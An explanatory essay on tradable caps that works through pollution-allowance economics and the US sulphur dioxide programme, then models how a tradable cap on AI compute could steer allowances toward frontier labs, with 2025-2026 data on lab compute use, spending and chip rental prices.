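# How gains from allowance trading steer capped compute toward frontier leaders

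## How trading emission allowances saves money

Under a tradable cap, a government limits the total amount of some activity, divides that total into rights, and lets the holders buy and sell them. Governments have used tradable caps mainly for pollution and fishing. Some researchers have proposed a tradable cap on compute, the processing work that AI chips do, but as of October 2026 no government runs one.

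When holders can trade capped rights, the rights tend to go to whoever will pay the most. In pollution markets, these transfers produce the savings. Under a compute cap, the highest bidders could be the companies building the most capable AI systems, the same companies the cap would be meant to restrain. The mechanism is easiest to see in pollution markets, the standard case in the economics of tradable caps.

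Engineers measure compute in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). AI developers use it mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, using a very large body of data, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the trained model, either for customers or inside the company. A frontier lab is a developer whose models are among the most capable at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

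A cap on compute would set a fixed limit on the total compute that all covered users together may use or install. An allowance is the right to use one unit of the capped quantity, which in a pollution programme is usually one ton of emissions. The initial allocation determines who receives the allowances, free or by auction, before any trade.

### An example with two plants

Suppose two power plants, A and B, have different owners and each emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The government caps their combined emissions at 100 tons a year and gives each owner 50 allowances. The plants now have to cut 100 tons between them.

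Each ton costs more to remove than the last. At plant A, the first ton costs 1 dollar to remove, the second costs 2 dollars, and the r-th costs r dollars. Plant B is older and harder to clean up, so its r-th ton costs 3r dollars. Economists call the cost of removing one more ton the marginal abatement cost. The total cost of removing r tons is the area under the marginal cost line, which is r²/2 dollars at A and 3r²/2 dollars at B.

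Without trade, each plant has to cut 50 tons. That costs 1,250 dollars at A and 3,750 dollars at B, or 5,000 dollars in all.

At this point, cutting one more ton would cost A's owner about 50 dollars, while the last ton cut at B cost about 150. If A's owner cuts an extra ton and sells the spare allowance to B's owner for 100 dollars, each gains about 50 dollars, and total emissions are still 100 tons. The next sale gains them slightly less, because A's marginal cost rises as it cuts more and B's falls as it cuts less. After ten sales, the two marginal costs are 60 and 120 dollars. After 25 sales, both are 75 dollars, and trade stops because freeing up another allowance would cost A's owner more than it would save B's owner.

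Plant A has then cut 75 tons at a cost of 2,812.50 dollars, and plant B has cut 25 tons at a cost of 937.50 dollars. The total is 3,750 dollars, a quarter less than without trade. If all 25 allowances sell at the final price of 75 dollars, B's owner pays A's owner 1,875 dollars. After that payment, A's owner bears a net cost of 937.50 dollars instead of 1,250, and B's owner bears 2,812.50 dollars instead of 3,750. The payment only moves money between the owners. The total saving of 1,250 dollars, which economists call the gains from trade, comes entirely from shifting 25 tons of cuts from the plant where they cost more to the plant where they cost less.

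Plant B now emits 75 tons and plant A emits 25, although they started with equal emissions and equal allowances. Plant B emits three times as much because cutting emissions costs more there. The saving depends on this difference. A rule that held each plant to 50 tons would raise the cost back to 5,000 dollars.

Trade saves more when the plants' marginal costs differ more. If B's marginal costs are k times A's, trade in this example saves a fraction ((k − 1)/(k + 1))² of the cost without trade. That is 25 per cent when k = 3, 4 per cent when k = 1.5, and zero when the plants are identical.

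### The rule and where it came from

In general, a given total cut in emissions costs least when the last ton removed costs the same at every source. If the last ton costs 60 dollars at one plant and 120 at another, having the first plant cut one more ton and the second one less saves 60 dollars.

A regulator who knew every plant's costs could order A to cut 75 tons and B to cut 25, but regulators rarely know that much. With a competitive market, they do not have to. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983) point out in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* that officials can issue the permits without any information about the costs of cutting. Each owner needs to know only its own plant's costs and the price of an allowance.

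Part of the reasoning goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which works through the case of a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbour's crops. A third steer destroys 3 dollars' worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him 3 dollars in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to 3 dollars to get rid of it, so keeping it costs him 3 dollars in forgone payment. Under either law he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than 3 dollars after his other costs, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

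This holds only if bargaining is free, which Coase called a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When that costs more than they would gain from the trade, the right stays with whoever had it first.

In *Pollution, Property and Prices*, the economist Dales (1968) proposed "markets in pollution rights". The government would choose an acceptable level of pollution, sell rights that added up to that level, and let the holders trade them. Berta (2020), in *Efficiency without Optimality*, explains that Dales left the level to politics because he thought nobody could measure the damage from pollution well enough to calculate an ideal amount. Economists could still help to reach the chosen level cheaply.

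In the two-plant example, a tax of 75 dollars a ton would lead the owners to make the same cuts as trading would. But officials who did not know the plants' costs would have to find that rate by trial and error, and Dales objected to the expense of those adjustments. With a cap, officials set total emissions directly and traders determine the price.

Berta notes that Dales never formally established that trade would minimise the total cost. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, supplied the proof. For a single market like the one above, the core of the argument is short. Let c(r) be what it costs a firm to cut r tons, p the price of an allowance, and a the number of allowances the firm received. A firm that would otherwise emit 100 tons needs 100 − r allowances, so it has to buy 100 − r − a of them (or sell, if that number is negative). Its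 total bill is

c(r) + p(100 − r − a).

A firm that cuts one more ton of emissions pays the marginal cost c′(r) and saves the allowance price p. It therefore keeps cutting until c′(r) = p. Since all firms face the same price, they end up with the same marginal cost, which is the condition for the lowest total cost.

The number a does not appear in that condition. Receiving more allowances makes a firm richer by a fixed sum and gives it no reason to cut more or less, because an allowance it uses is an allowance it could have sold. The final pattern of emissions is thus independent of who received the allowances. The two-plant example gives these results for four initial allocations, all at a price of 75 dollars:

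| Initial allocation | A emits (tons) | B emits (tons) | Cost of the cuts | Net bill, A's owner | Net bill, B's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 free to each | 25 | 75 | $3,750 | $937.50 | $2,812.50 |
| All 100 free to A | 25 | 75 | $3,750 | $2,812.50 profit | $6,562.50 |
| All 100 free to B | 25 | 75 | $3,750 | $4,687.50 | $937.50 profit |
| All sold at auction | 25 | 75 | $3,750 | $4,687.50 | $6,562.50 |

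Both owners' bills are high in the auction because the government collects 7,500 dollars. Legislators can distribute the allowances in whatever way wins enough votes, and Krupnick and colleagues consider that flexibility extremely important for a politically feasible system.

Montgomery's model covered a harder problem, in which pollution drifts from many sources to many places. He proved that trading reaches the cheapest outcome from any initial allocation when each licence permits a certain concentration of pollution at one place. When licences instead permit a given amount of emissions at the source, and a rule forbids any trade that raises pollution anywhere, only certain initial allocations lead to the cheapest outcome. Krupnick and colleagues attributed this limitation to the trading rule, which they thought needlessly strict, and showed that a looser rule removes it. If a ton does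 the same harm wherever it is emitted, the complication disappears and a single market is enough.

The proof also assumes that no trader is large enough to move the price and that every firm tries to keep its costs down. Electricity companies, which made up the first large American market, often have weak reasons to do so. According to VoxEU's *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, state regulation of a power company's rate of return can discourage it from minimising the cost of its emissions, and the initial allocation can then affect both the final pattern and the total cost.

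### Savings in the US sulphur dioxide programme

In 1990 the US Congress created a market in allowances for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-burning power plants that causes acid rain. The eventual cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the plants had emitted in 1980. The programme covered the 110 dirtiest plants from 1995 and nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Owners received most of the allowances free, according to how much fuel their plants had burned in 1985–87. They could move allowances between their own plants, sell them, or save them for later years.

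Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, estimated how much trade could save and how much of that saving plant owners had achieved. A power plant can cut sulphur dioxide by switching to low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the exhaust gas. The researchers used records for 1985–94 to estimate marginal abatement cost curves for the generating units that relied on switching coal. They then added up areas under the curves, as in the two-plant example, to find the lowest cost of meeting the cap. They compared this with the cost of a rule without trade that would hold every unit to the same emission rate per unit of fuel energy.

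For the mature market, modelled for 2010, the uniform rule would cost 1.82 billion dollars a year and the cheapest solution 1.04 billion (all figures in 1995 dollars). Trade could therefore save about 784 million dollars a year, or 43 per cent.

The size of that saving depends heavily on what trading is compared with. If Congress had forced plants to install scrubbers, as some earlier bills proposed, the cost would have been about 2.6 billion dollars, and the trading programme would have saved about 1.6 billion of that. But roughly half of that larger saving would come from letting owners choose how to cut emissions, which the uniform rule also allows.

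Earlier forecasts were much higher. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, an auditing agency of Congress, predicted that trading would save 3.1 billion dollars a year. Carlson and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cheaper low-sulphur coal and better technology, which lowered costs with or without trading. Cheaper rail transport also brought low-sulphur coal within reach of distant plants, which made plants' costs more alike and reduced the gains from trading. But the researchers' own model gives this explanation only limited support. With 1989 coal prices and technology, it gives a gain of about 770 million dollars, almost the same as their main estimate, so most of the gap to the 1994 forecast probably has other causes.

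The results for the first two years were poor:

| Year | Uniform rule, no trade | Cheapest solution | Estimated actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $802 million | $552 million | $832 million |
| 1996 | $777 million | $571 million | $910 million |

On these estimates, owners missed 280 million dollars of possible savings in 1995 and 339 million in 1996, and spent slightly more than they would have under the uniform rule. That comparison is shaky for 1995, because Carlson and colleagues also cite an industry survey that put the actual cost at 728 million dollars, less than the uniform rule would have cost. Both estimates of the actual 1995 cost are well above the cost of the cheapest solution.

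One reason is that few companies traded at first. Many owners had long-term coal contracts, and the model leaves out the expense of changing them, so it probably makes the early years look worse than they were. Regulation was also an obstacle. To protect the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal, some states guaranteed that companies could recover the cost of scrubbers from customers but left cost recovery for other methods uncertain. Congress had the same aim when it offered 3.5 million bonus allowances to companies that installed scrubbers.

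The price of allowances did not reveal the missed savings. In 1997 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the programme, pointed out that industry had predicted a price of 1,500 dollars a ton and that allowances were selling for under 100. Carlson and colleagues reject this as evidence that trade had cut costs. At a typical plant in the first phase, cheaper fuel had lowered the marginal cost by about 200 dollars a ton and better technology by about 50 dollars over the preceding decade. Allowances sold for around 90 dollars, close to the marginal cost in the modelled cheapest solution (101 dollars in 1995 and 71 in 1996), but that price reflected only the companies that traded, so the others could miss every opportunity to save without affecting it.

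Trade did pick up, and later evidence is more favourable. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, studied how 761 generating units complied in 2002 and estimated that they spent about 200 million dollars less than under a uniform rule with the same total emissions. That is around a quarter of the saving that Carlson and colleagues forecast for the mature market, although the two figures are not directly comparable. Owners in 2002 were still using saved and purchased allowances, so these units faced a looser limit than the forecast assumed, which left less for trade to save. A single-year estimate also omits the benefit of saving allowances for later. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues treat 200 million dollars as a lower bound.

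### What makes the saving a clear gain

These savings count only what owners spend on cutting emissions. Concluding that society gains as well requires assuming that the harm depends on total emissions and not on who emits them. Plant B can then emit 75 tons and plant A 25 without leaving anyone worse off than if each had emitted 50. Carbon dioxide fits this assumption well because it mixes through the whole atmosphere, and a ton warms the climate equally wherever it comes from. Krupnick and colleagues observe that most air and water pollutants do not fit it, because their damage depends on where the source is. Sulphur dioxide was one of these pollutants, and trades moved its emissions towards more populated areas, which raised the damage to health.

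## Where capped compute ends up when allowances can be traded

A company that has to use less compute does so mainly by giving up work, such as a training run or serving some of its customers, whereas a power plant that has to emit less can buy cleaner coal or a scrubber. The marginal value of compute, which is what one more unit is worth to a user, therefore takes the place of the marginal abatement cost in a pollution market, so allowances move from users with a low marginal value to users with a high one.

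The value of additional compute normally falls as a user gets more of it, because users tend to run their most valuable jobs first. Where the allowances end up depends on how valuable each user's work is and how fast the value of additional compute falls for that user.

### Shares when all users respond alike to price

Suppose that a user i who already has q units of compute values one more unit at

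a_i × q^(−1/e).

The weight a_i is larger for users with more valuable work, and e sets how quickly the value falls. Let p be the full price of a unit of compute, which is the ordinary cost of chips and electricity (the same for everyone here) plus the price of an allowance. The user keeps adding compute until another unit is worth exactly p. Setting a_i × q^(−1/e) equal to p and solving for q gives

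q_i = (a_i / p)^e.

Therefore e is the price elasticity of demand, which means that use falls by about e per cent when the price rises by 1 per cent. Economists call demand elastic if e is above one and inelastic if it is below one.

The amounts that all users buy have to add up to the cap. Dividing user i's amount by that total cancels the price and leaves user i's share of the cap:

share of i = a_i^e / (a_1^e + a_2^e + … + a_n^e).

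To illustrate the formula, suppose three users, A, B and C, have weights of 60, 25 and 15. These numbers do not describe real companies.

| Elasticity e | Fall in marginal value when a user's compute doubles | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 2 | 29% | 81% | 14% | 5% |

With an elasticity of 2, marginal value falls slowly, so A buys a lot of compute before its bids drop to the level of B's and C's. With an elasticity of 0.5, A's bids drop quickly, which leaves more compute for B and C.

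The formula does not include the size of the cap. Halving the cap raises the price until every user has halved its use, so the shares stay the same. If a government handed out allowances in proportion to past use, nobody would have a reason to trade. Trade would concentrate compute only if the government spread the allowances more evenly than that. For example, if the elasticity were 1 and each user received a third of the allowances, A would buy more until it held 60 per cent.

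### A leader that responds less to price

The result changes when users have different elasticities. Suppose a frontier leader uses 50 units of compute before any cap, at a price of 1, and all other users together use another 50. The leader's elasticity is 0.5 and the others' is 1.5. These values are again invented. At a full price p, the leader uses 50 × p^(−0.5) units and the others use 50 × p^(−1.5).

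The government now halves the total to 50 units. If it gives each side 25 allowances and forbids trade, the leader's marginal value rises to 4, while the others' rises to about 1.59. The first allowance sold to the leader would therefore create about 2.4 in private value.

If the government permits trade, the leader buys allowances until both sides have the same marginal value. The price then has to satisfy

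50 × p^(−0.5) + 50 × p^(−1.5) = 50.

Substituting x = p^(−0.5) gives x + x³ = 1, so x ≈ 0.682 and the full price p is about 2.15. The ordinary cost of compute is 1, so an allowance sells for about 1.15. The leader uses 34.1 units and the others use 15.9.

The leader has bought about 9.1 allowances from the others. The extra compute adds about 26.7 to the value of the leader's work, and giving it up takes about 16.7 from the value of the others' work, so the gains from trade are about 10. Both sides gain because the leader pays the others about 10.5 for the allowances and the others no longer pay the ordinary cost of running that compute.

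The leader's share of all compute has risen from 50 to 68 per cent, but its compute use has fallen from 50 units to 34.1. A proportional cut without trade would have taken 25 units from the leader. The leader recovers 9.1 of those units through trade, a little over a third of the cut. The cap still limits the leader, which has lost almost a third of its compute and could not get more than 50 units even if it bought every allowance.

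A tighter cap pushes the leader's share and its use in opposite directions:

| Total cap | Full price | Leader's use without trade | Leader's use with trade | Others' use with trade | Leader's share with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 75 | 1.35 | 37.5 | 43.1 | 31.9 | 57% |
| 50 | 2.15 | 25 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 68% |
| 25 | 5.57 | 12.5 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 85% |
| 10 | 26.9 | 5 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 96% |

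The leader's use falls in every row because a smaller total raises the price, which makes every user cut back. Its share rises because it cuts back by a smaller percentage than the others. In general, a user's share grows as the price rises if its elasticity is below the average for all users, weighted by how much compute each one uses.

In the three-user example, compute became concentrated because all users had a high elasticity, so compute moved readily to whoever had the most valuable work. Here the leader gains because its elasticity is lower than the other users', so it gives up less compute as the price rises.

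The final split depends only on the ratio between the two elasticities. If they were 0.25 for the leader and 0.75 for the others, the leader would still end up with 34.1 units and the others with 15.9, but the full price would be about 4.6. If the two sides swapped elasticities, the leader would sell allowances and end up with 15.9 units, so trade would restrain it more than a proportional cut does.

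The example also holds each side's demand fixed, but a frontier lab's demand may grow. Because the cap limits only total use, the lab could then increase its own use at the expense of the others. If the leader came to want twice as much compute at every price while the cap stayed at 50 units, its use would rise from 34.1 to 45.3 units, leaving 4.7 for the others.

### Giving the allowances to small users

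By Montgomery's result, giving most of the allowances to universities and start-ups to limit concentration would not change who uses the compute. If the others in the example received all 50 allowances, the leader would still use 34.1 units, but it would pay about 39 for its allowances instead of 10.5. If the leader received all 50, it would sell 15.9 of them for about 18. A start-up gains by selling a free allowance for 1.15 unless using it would earn more than that after the ordinary cost of compute.

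Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, derive the same result for a single company. They propose a tradable cap on the power that companies use for inference, with free allowances, partly to help smaller companies and academics. In their model, the loss from a model's errors shrinks as 1/x^k when a company uses x operations, where k is a positive number. If an operation costs a and the right to run it costs b, the company uses

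x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

operations. The number of operations its free allowances cover determines only how many it buys or sells.

Bornstein and Bedi expect efficient small companies to sell spare allowances and spend some of the money on computing equipment. That could help a start-up survive. But any new chips would need allowances too, so small companies as a group could use more compute only if they outbid other buyers or kept allowances they would otherwise have sold. The model also takes the allowance price as given and does not require total purchases to equal total sales, so it cannot show which companies would end up with the compute.

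Their proposal would also tie each company's free allocation of allowances to its own computing, but the formula treats that allocation as fixed. If a company expects to earn more allowances later by using compute now, it has a reason to use more. If every company earned allowances at the same rate, the allowance price would rise until total use met the cap again, and the split of compute between companies would stay the same. If the government set a higher rate for some companies, as the proposal allows, those companies would end up with more compute. The independence result therefore applies only to free allocations of a fixed size.

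### What could weaken the flow

Trading costs money, as Coase warned, and *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control* (Stavins, 1995) shows how much this can matter. In a programme for trading water-pollution permits on the Fox River in Wisconsin, administrative requirements wiped out almost all the potential gains. Trade in rights to put lead in gasoline was much more active in the 1980s. The rules were light, and the oil refineries that held the rights were already used to doing business with one another.

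If moving one allowance in the leader example costs 0.5, more than two-fifths of the allowance price, trade stops when the leader's marginal value is still 0.5 above the others'. The leader starts with 25 allowances and ends up with 31.8 units instead of 34.1. Even this cost reduces the number of allowances traded by only about a quarter, and it would have to exceed 2.4 per allowance to prevent trade altogether.

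Stavins found that the initial allocation still has no effect on final use when each additional allowance costs the same to trade. In the example, this holds as long as the leader is a buyer. If the leader started with all 50 allowances and had to sell, it would stop at 36.4 units.

The initial allocation matters more if the cost of trading each allowance rises with the size of the trade. Small users who received more allowances would then end up using more compute. Stavins thought this unlikely unless each deal also carries a high fixed cost, because traders could otherwise split a large deal into smaller ones. Brokers may instead give discounts on large trades, which would make it easier for a leader to buy in bulk. A university might decide that selling a few spare allowances is not worth the paperwork, but such small holdings would have little effect on the total.

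Limited credit may also leave a user unable to pay what compute is worth to it. A start-up that could get 3 of value from a unit but cannot borrow will lose an auction to a rich company that could get only 2.5. Free allowances would change who gets the compute in this case, because the start-up could use allowances that it could not have bought. A leader that had already borrowed heavily might also reach a credit limit and buy less than the formula predicts.

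Many universities work within fixed budgets instead of maximising profit. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 10 for compute. At a full price of 2.15 per unit, it can afford about 4.7 units. Five free allowances would be worth another 5.7, and if the laboratory spent that value on compute too, it could afford about 7.3 units. For users like this, free allowances do increase compute use.

Some holders might refuse to sell at any price, perhaps because they oppose the leader's work. If all the others in the example refused, the leader would be left with 25 units. If only a few did, the leader could buy from the rest at a somewhat higher price. If holders kept 10 of the 50 allowances and left them unused, the effect would be the same as tightening the cap. The leader's use would fall from 34.1 to 29.6 units, but its share of the remaining compute would rise from 68 to 74 per cent.

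Banking, which means saving allowances for later years, loosens the limit in any single year. Suppose the leader acquires 34.1 allowances in each of three years, uses 20 in each of the first two and saves the rest. It could then use 62.3 units in the third year, more than the whole annual cap of 50 and more than it used before the cap. This would help a lab preparing a very large training run. Bornstein and Bedi's proposal permits banking, but their single-year analysis leaves it out.

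In their 2010 paper *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, Hahn and Stavins found support in some pollution markets, but not all, for the idea that the initial allocation does not matter. The possible reasons they list for its failure are market power, transaction costs, owners who do not minimise costs, and allocations that depend on the holder's behaviour.

### Evidence on how compute users respond to price

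The examples show that the direction of trade depends on whether the leader's demand is less elastic than everyone else's. Most published estimates of elasticity cover customers who rent computers or buy the output of AI models, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier labs.

Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016), in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, found that companies buying or renting servers hardly responded to price, while users of public clouds responded more strongly. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, report that the cloud elasticity estimate was 1.2 and was for Amazon's rental service in 2013. A gap between companies that run their own servers and cloud customers would resemble the one in the leader example, but these data predate the generative AI boom.

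Newer estimates for cloud computing are lower. Hull and Sattath cite one study that found average elasticities of 0.629 to 0.942 for different groups of virtual machines (rented shares of a physical computer), and another that estimated about 0.5. In the first study, only one category of large customers had an elasticity slightly above one. If frontier labs resembled those customers, their demand would be more elastic than that of other users, and trade would move allowances away from them.

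Replacing the invented elasticities with the two ends of this range changes the result. If the leader had an elasticity of 0.629 and the others 0.942, halving the total would raise the leader's share from 50 to 57 per cent, rather than to 68. If the two values were swapped, its share would fall to 43 per cent. This is only another illustration, because the groups in the study are types of machine, not types of AI developer.

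In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured demand for tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies bill for inference. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Their preferred estimates, which they call preliminary, put the short-run elasticity just above one. They compared day-to-day price differences between providers of the same model, but could not fully rule out that changes in demand also affected prices.

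That figure probably overstates how much total use would fall under a cap. When one provider raises its price, a developer can switch to another provider of the same model, and the estimate counts the switch as a fall in demand. An allowance price would raise costs at every provider, so switching would save much less. The cloud estimates have a similar problem if customers can move from one type of machine to another.

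*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that also uses OpenRouter data, describes overall demand as inelastic but finds large differences between users. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists and automated development work move to cheaper models. A lab that mostly serves such businesses could pass on much of the allowance price and keep most of its sales. Its own demand for inference compute would then be fairly inelastic, as in the example, but this is little evidence about its demand for training compute.

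Demand may also respond more strongly to price over several years than over a few days. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that cheaper tokens lead developers to design AI agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task) to use more compute. A lasting rise in price could have the opposite effect. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they say matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost after US export controls restricted its access to the best chips. If frontier labs could replace compute with better methods more easily than other users could, their demand would be more elastic, and they would sell allowances rather than buy them.

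## Which users would pay most for scarce compute

In the earlier example, the frontier leader gains compute through trade because its demand responds less to price than everyone else's. Published estimates of price elasticity give little information about real frontier labs. But AI developers already compete for a limited supply of chips, so the chips they buy and rent, and the prices they pay, are more direct evidence of who would outbid whom for allowances.

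Those purchases could support three separate claims. Compute may be moving from social networks, ordinary firms and other users to frontier labs as a group. It may be moving from other labs to a single leader. Or, inside the labs, it may be moving from serving paying customers to capabilities research. Any one of these can be true without the others. For instance, the labs could outbid everyone else and then use all the extra compute to serve customers.

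Today's market also differs from a capped one because chip makers keep adding supply, so a lab can use more compute without anyone else using less. Renting more chips shows that a lab values them at more than today's price, but not how many it would keep if the price doubled.

### Who owns AI chips and who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from around 60 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

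Chip use is harder to estimate than chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each of five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned them. It measures each developer's mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many operations per second.

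| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the five medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

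The medians add up to about 6.1 million. By then chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five labs would then have used 38 per cent of the world's working AI compute in the first case and 51 per cent in the second. Epoch AI thinks they probably used less than half.

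Smaller developers of language models and companies that run freely downloadable models probably used much of the rest. AI systems for images, sound, biology and robotics also need chips, as do recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on social networks.

If a government gave out allowances in proportion to compute use at the end of 2025, the five labs would therefore start with between a third and a half of them. Trade would raise that share only if the labs bought more allowances than they sold.

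Recent growth suggests that at least two of them would try. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Anthropic's compute is probably growing even faster. Epoch AI illustrates that if the two companies have 20 per cent of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. This projection is based on a short period, and the growth rates could easily change.

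### What the labs spend and what they earn

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, up from $2.5 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its 2025 spending was about one and a half times its revenue of about $4.5 billion, and it relied on investors for the difference. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

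In 2026 Anthropic's revenue overtook its compute spending. Its run rate, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 to 30 billion by the end of March, and was reportedly close to 45 billion by May. Its compute spending reportedly doubled from about 3 billion dollars in the first quarter to 6 billion in the second, or 24 billion at an annual rate. Compute spending thus fell from about 150 per cent of revenue to a little over half. The comparison is rough because a run rate differs from revenue received.

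Anthropic's long-term commitments are much larger than either figure. They include 100 billion dollars over ten years for capacity from Amazon, 30 billion for Microsoft's cloud and 50 billion for data centres built with Fluidstack, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. A deal with SpaceX could add nearly 45 billion. The total is about 225 billion dollars, fifty times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but Anthropic will pay over many years and can leave the SpaceX contract early.

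Frontier labs can bid high for compute because investors fund spending that the labs expect to cover with revenue years from now. But this demand could fall quickly, because a lab that spends more than it earns would have to cut its bids if investors lost confidence.

Smaller firms have much less access to credit. According to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*, many small companies that buy and rent compute face double-digit interest rates and cannot get the very large contracts that labs and cloud companies sign with each other. In an allowance market, these credit limits would move some compute to frontier labs.

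### Rental prices in 2026

The price of AI chips usually falls as newer ones arrive. An hour on an H100 cost up to $8 in early 2024 and less than $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, a newspaper column from October 2026. By that month, the price had climbed back to about $2.77, and an hour on a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, cost about $5.86.

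Estimates of the rise in chip rental prices vary widely. In May, Epoch AI put it at about 30 per cent since the start of the year. Semafor reported that the price of Blackwell chips had doubled since February and that H100 prices had risen 63 per cent in one month, according to the data company Ornn. Ornn and its competitor Silicon Data rely on data from smaller cloud providers, whose prices swing more than those in the rest of the market. Neither company can see the private contracts between the biggest buyers and sellers, so their indexes do not track what frontier labs pay.

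Anthropic and OpenAI kept buying compute as prices rose. In April, Anthropic signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. OpenAI had added Amazon in February. Epoch AI considers the two labs the most likely cause of the tight supply and higher prices.

If that is right, the price rise is poor evidence about the labs' elasticity. Their customers wanted much more, so the labs were willing to buy more compute at every price, and their buying pushed the price up. The events of 2026 resemble the version of the leader example in which the leader starts to want twice as much compute, and so takes compute from other users even if its elasticity is no lower than theirs.

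A futures market, in which two parties fix a price now for a later date, would show what traders expect compute to cost. In August 2026, the American exchange company CME Group (2026) announced that it would launch futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on 5 October if regulators allowed it. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is planning similar contracts with Ornn.

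Neither exchange had started trading by November. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comment in August on the underlying rental market and the risk of manipulation, as Reuters reported, and received more than 100 responses. It extended its review of CME's contracts to 9 November, according to Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung*. It then added a delay of at least 60 days, which puts the earliest start in early 2027, according to UDN's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing the *Financial Times*.

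Even when trading starts, futures based on these indexes will reflect the labs' private contracts only indirectly. But the futures may help smaller bidders. Semafor notes that banks might lend more readily to a challenger that could protect itself against changes in compute prices.

### Demand from cloud customers and advertising

Google owns more AI compute than any other company and has a frontier lab, DeepMind, yet it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The other half goes to DeepMind and Google's own services. If DeepMind could make better use of every chip than anyone else, Google would have reason to stop renting chips out.

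This is weaker evidence against the labs than it appears. Google's cloud business also runs Gemini models for companies, and Anthropic is one of its large outside customers. Some of the compute that DeepMind does not get therefore still goes to frontier AI. Long contracts may also prevent Google from taking chips back when DeepMind's needs grow.

Outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems. Epoch AI thinks frontier AI's share may have grown since then, because Meta changed its priorities late that year. Recommender systems support the advertising that pays for Meta's business, so the company might keep most of them running even if compute became much more expensive. If advertising demand for compute is less sensitive to price than demand from frontier labs, tightening a cap would shift compute towards advertising.

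There is therefore fairly good evidence that compute flowed to frontier labs as a group in 2025 and 2026, when at least OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining on other users. But most of that gain came from growing demand and ample funding. It is unclear how the labs would compare with advertisers and large cloud customers at two or three times the current price, and that comparison determines how far a tight cap would concentrate compute.

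### Whether the largest lab is pulling away

OpenAI probably used the most compute of any lab at the end of 2025, but its lead over DeepMind was small and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute rose from 54 per cent of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 to 68 per cent a year later.

Labs further behind have also been spending heavily. Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". From late 2025 it signed large contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, although it already owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute. SpaceX lost more than $6 billion on AI in 2025, about four times its loss the year before, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

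A lab that is behind may value extra compute at least as much as the leader does. It needs to train new models to catch up, and it may have a rich parent company. In an allowance market, bids from Meta and SpaceX would limit how much the leader could buy.

### Anthropic's deal for SpaceX's compute

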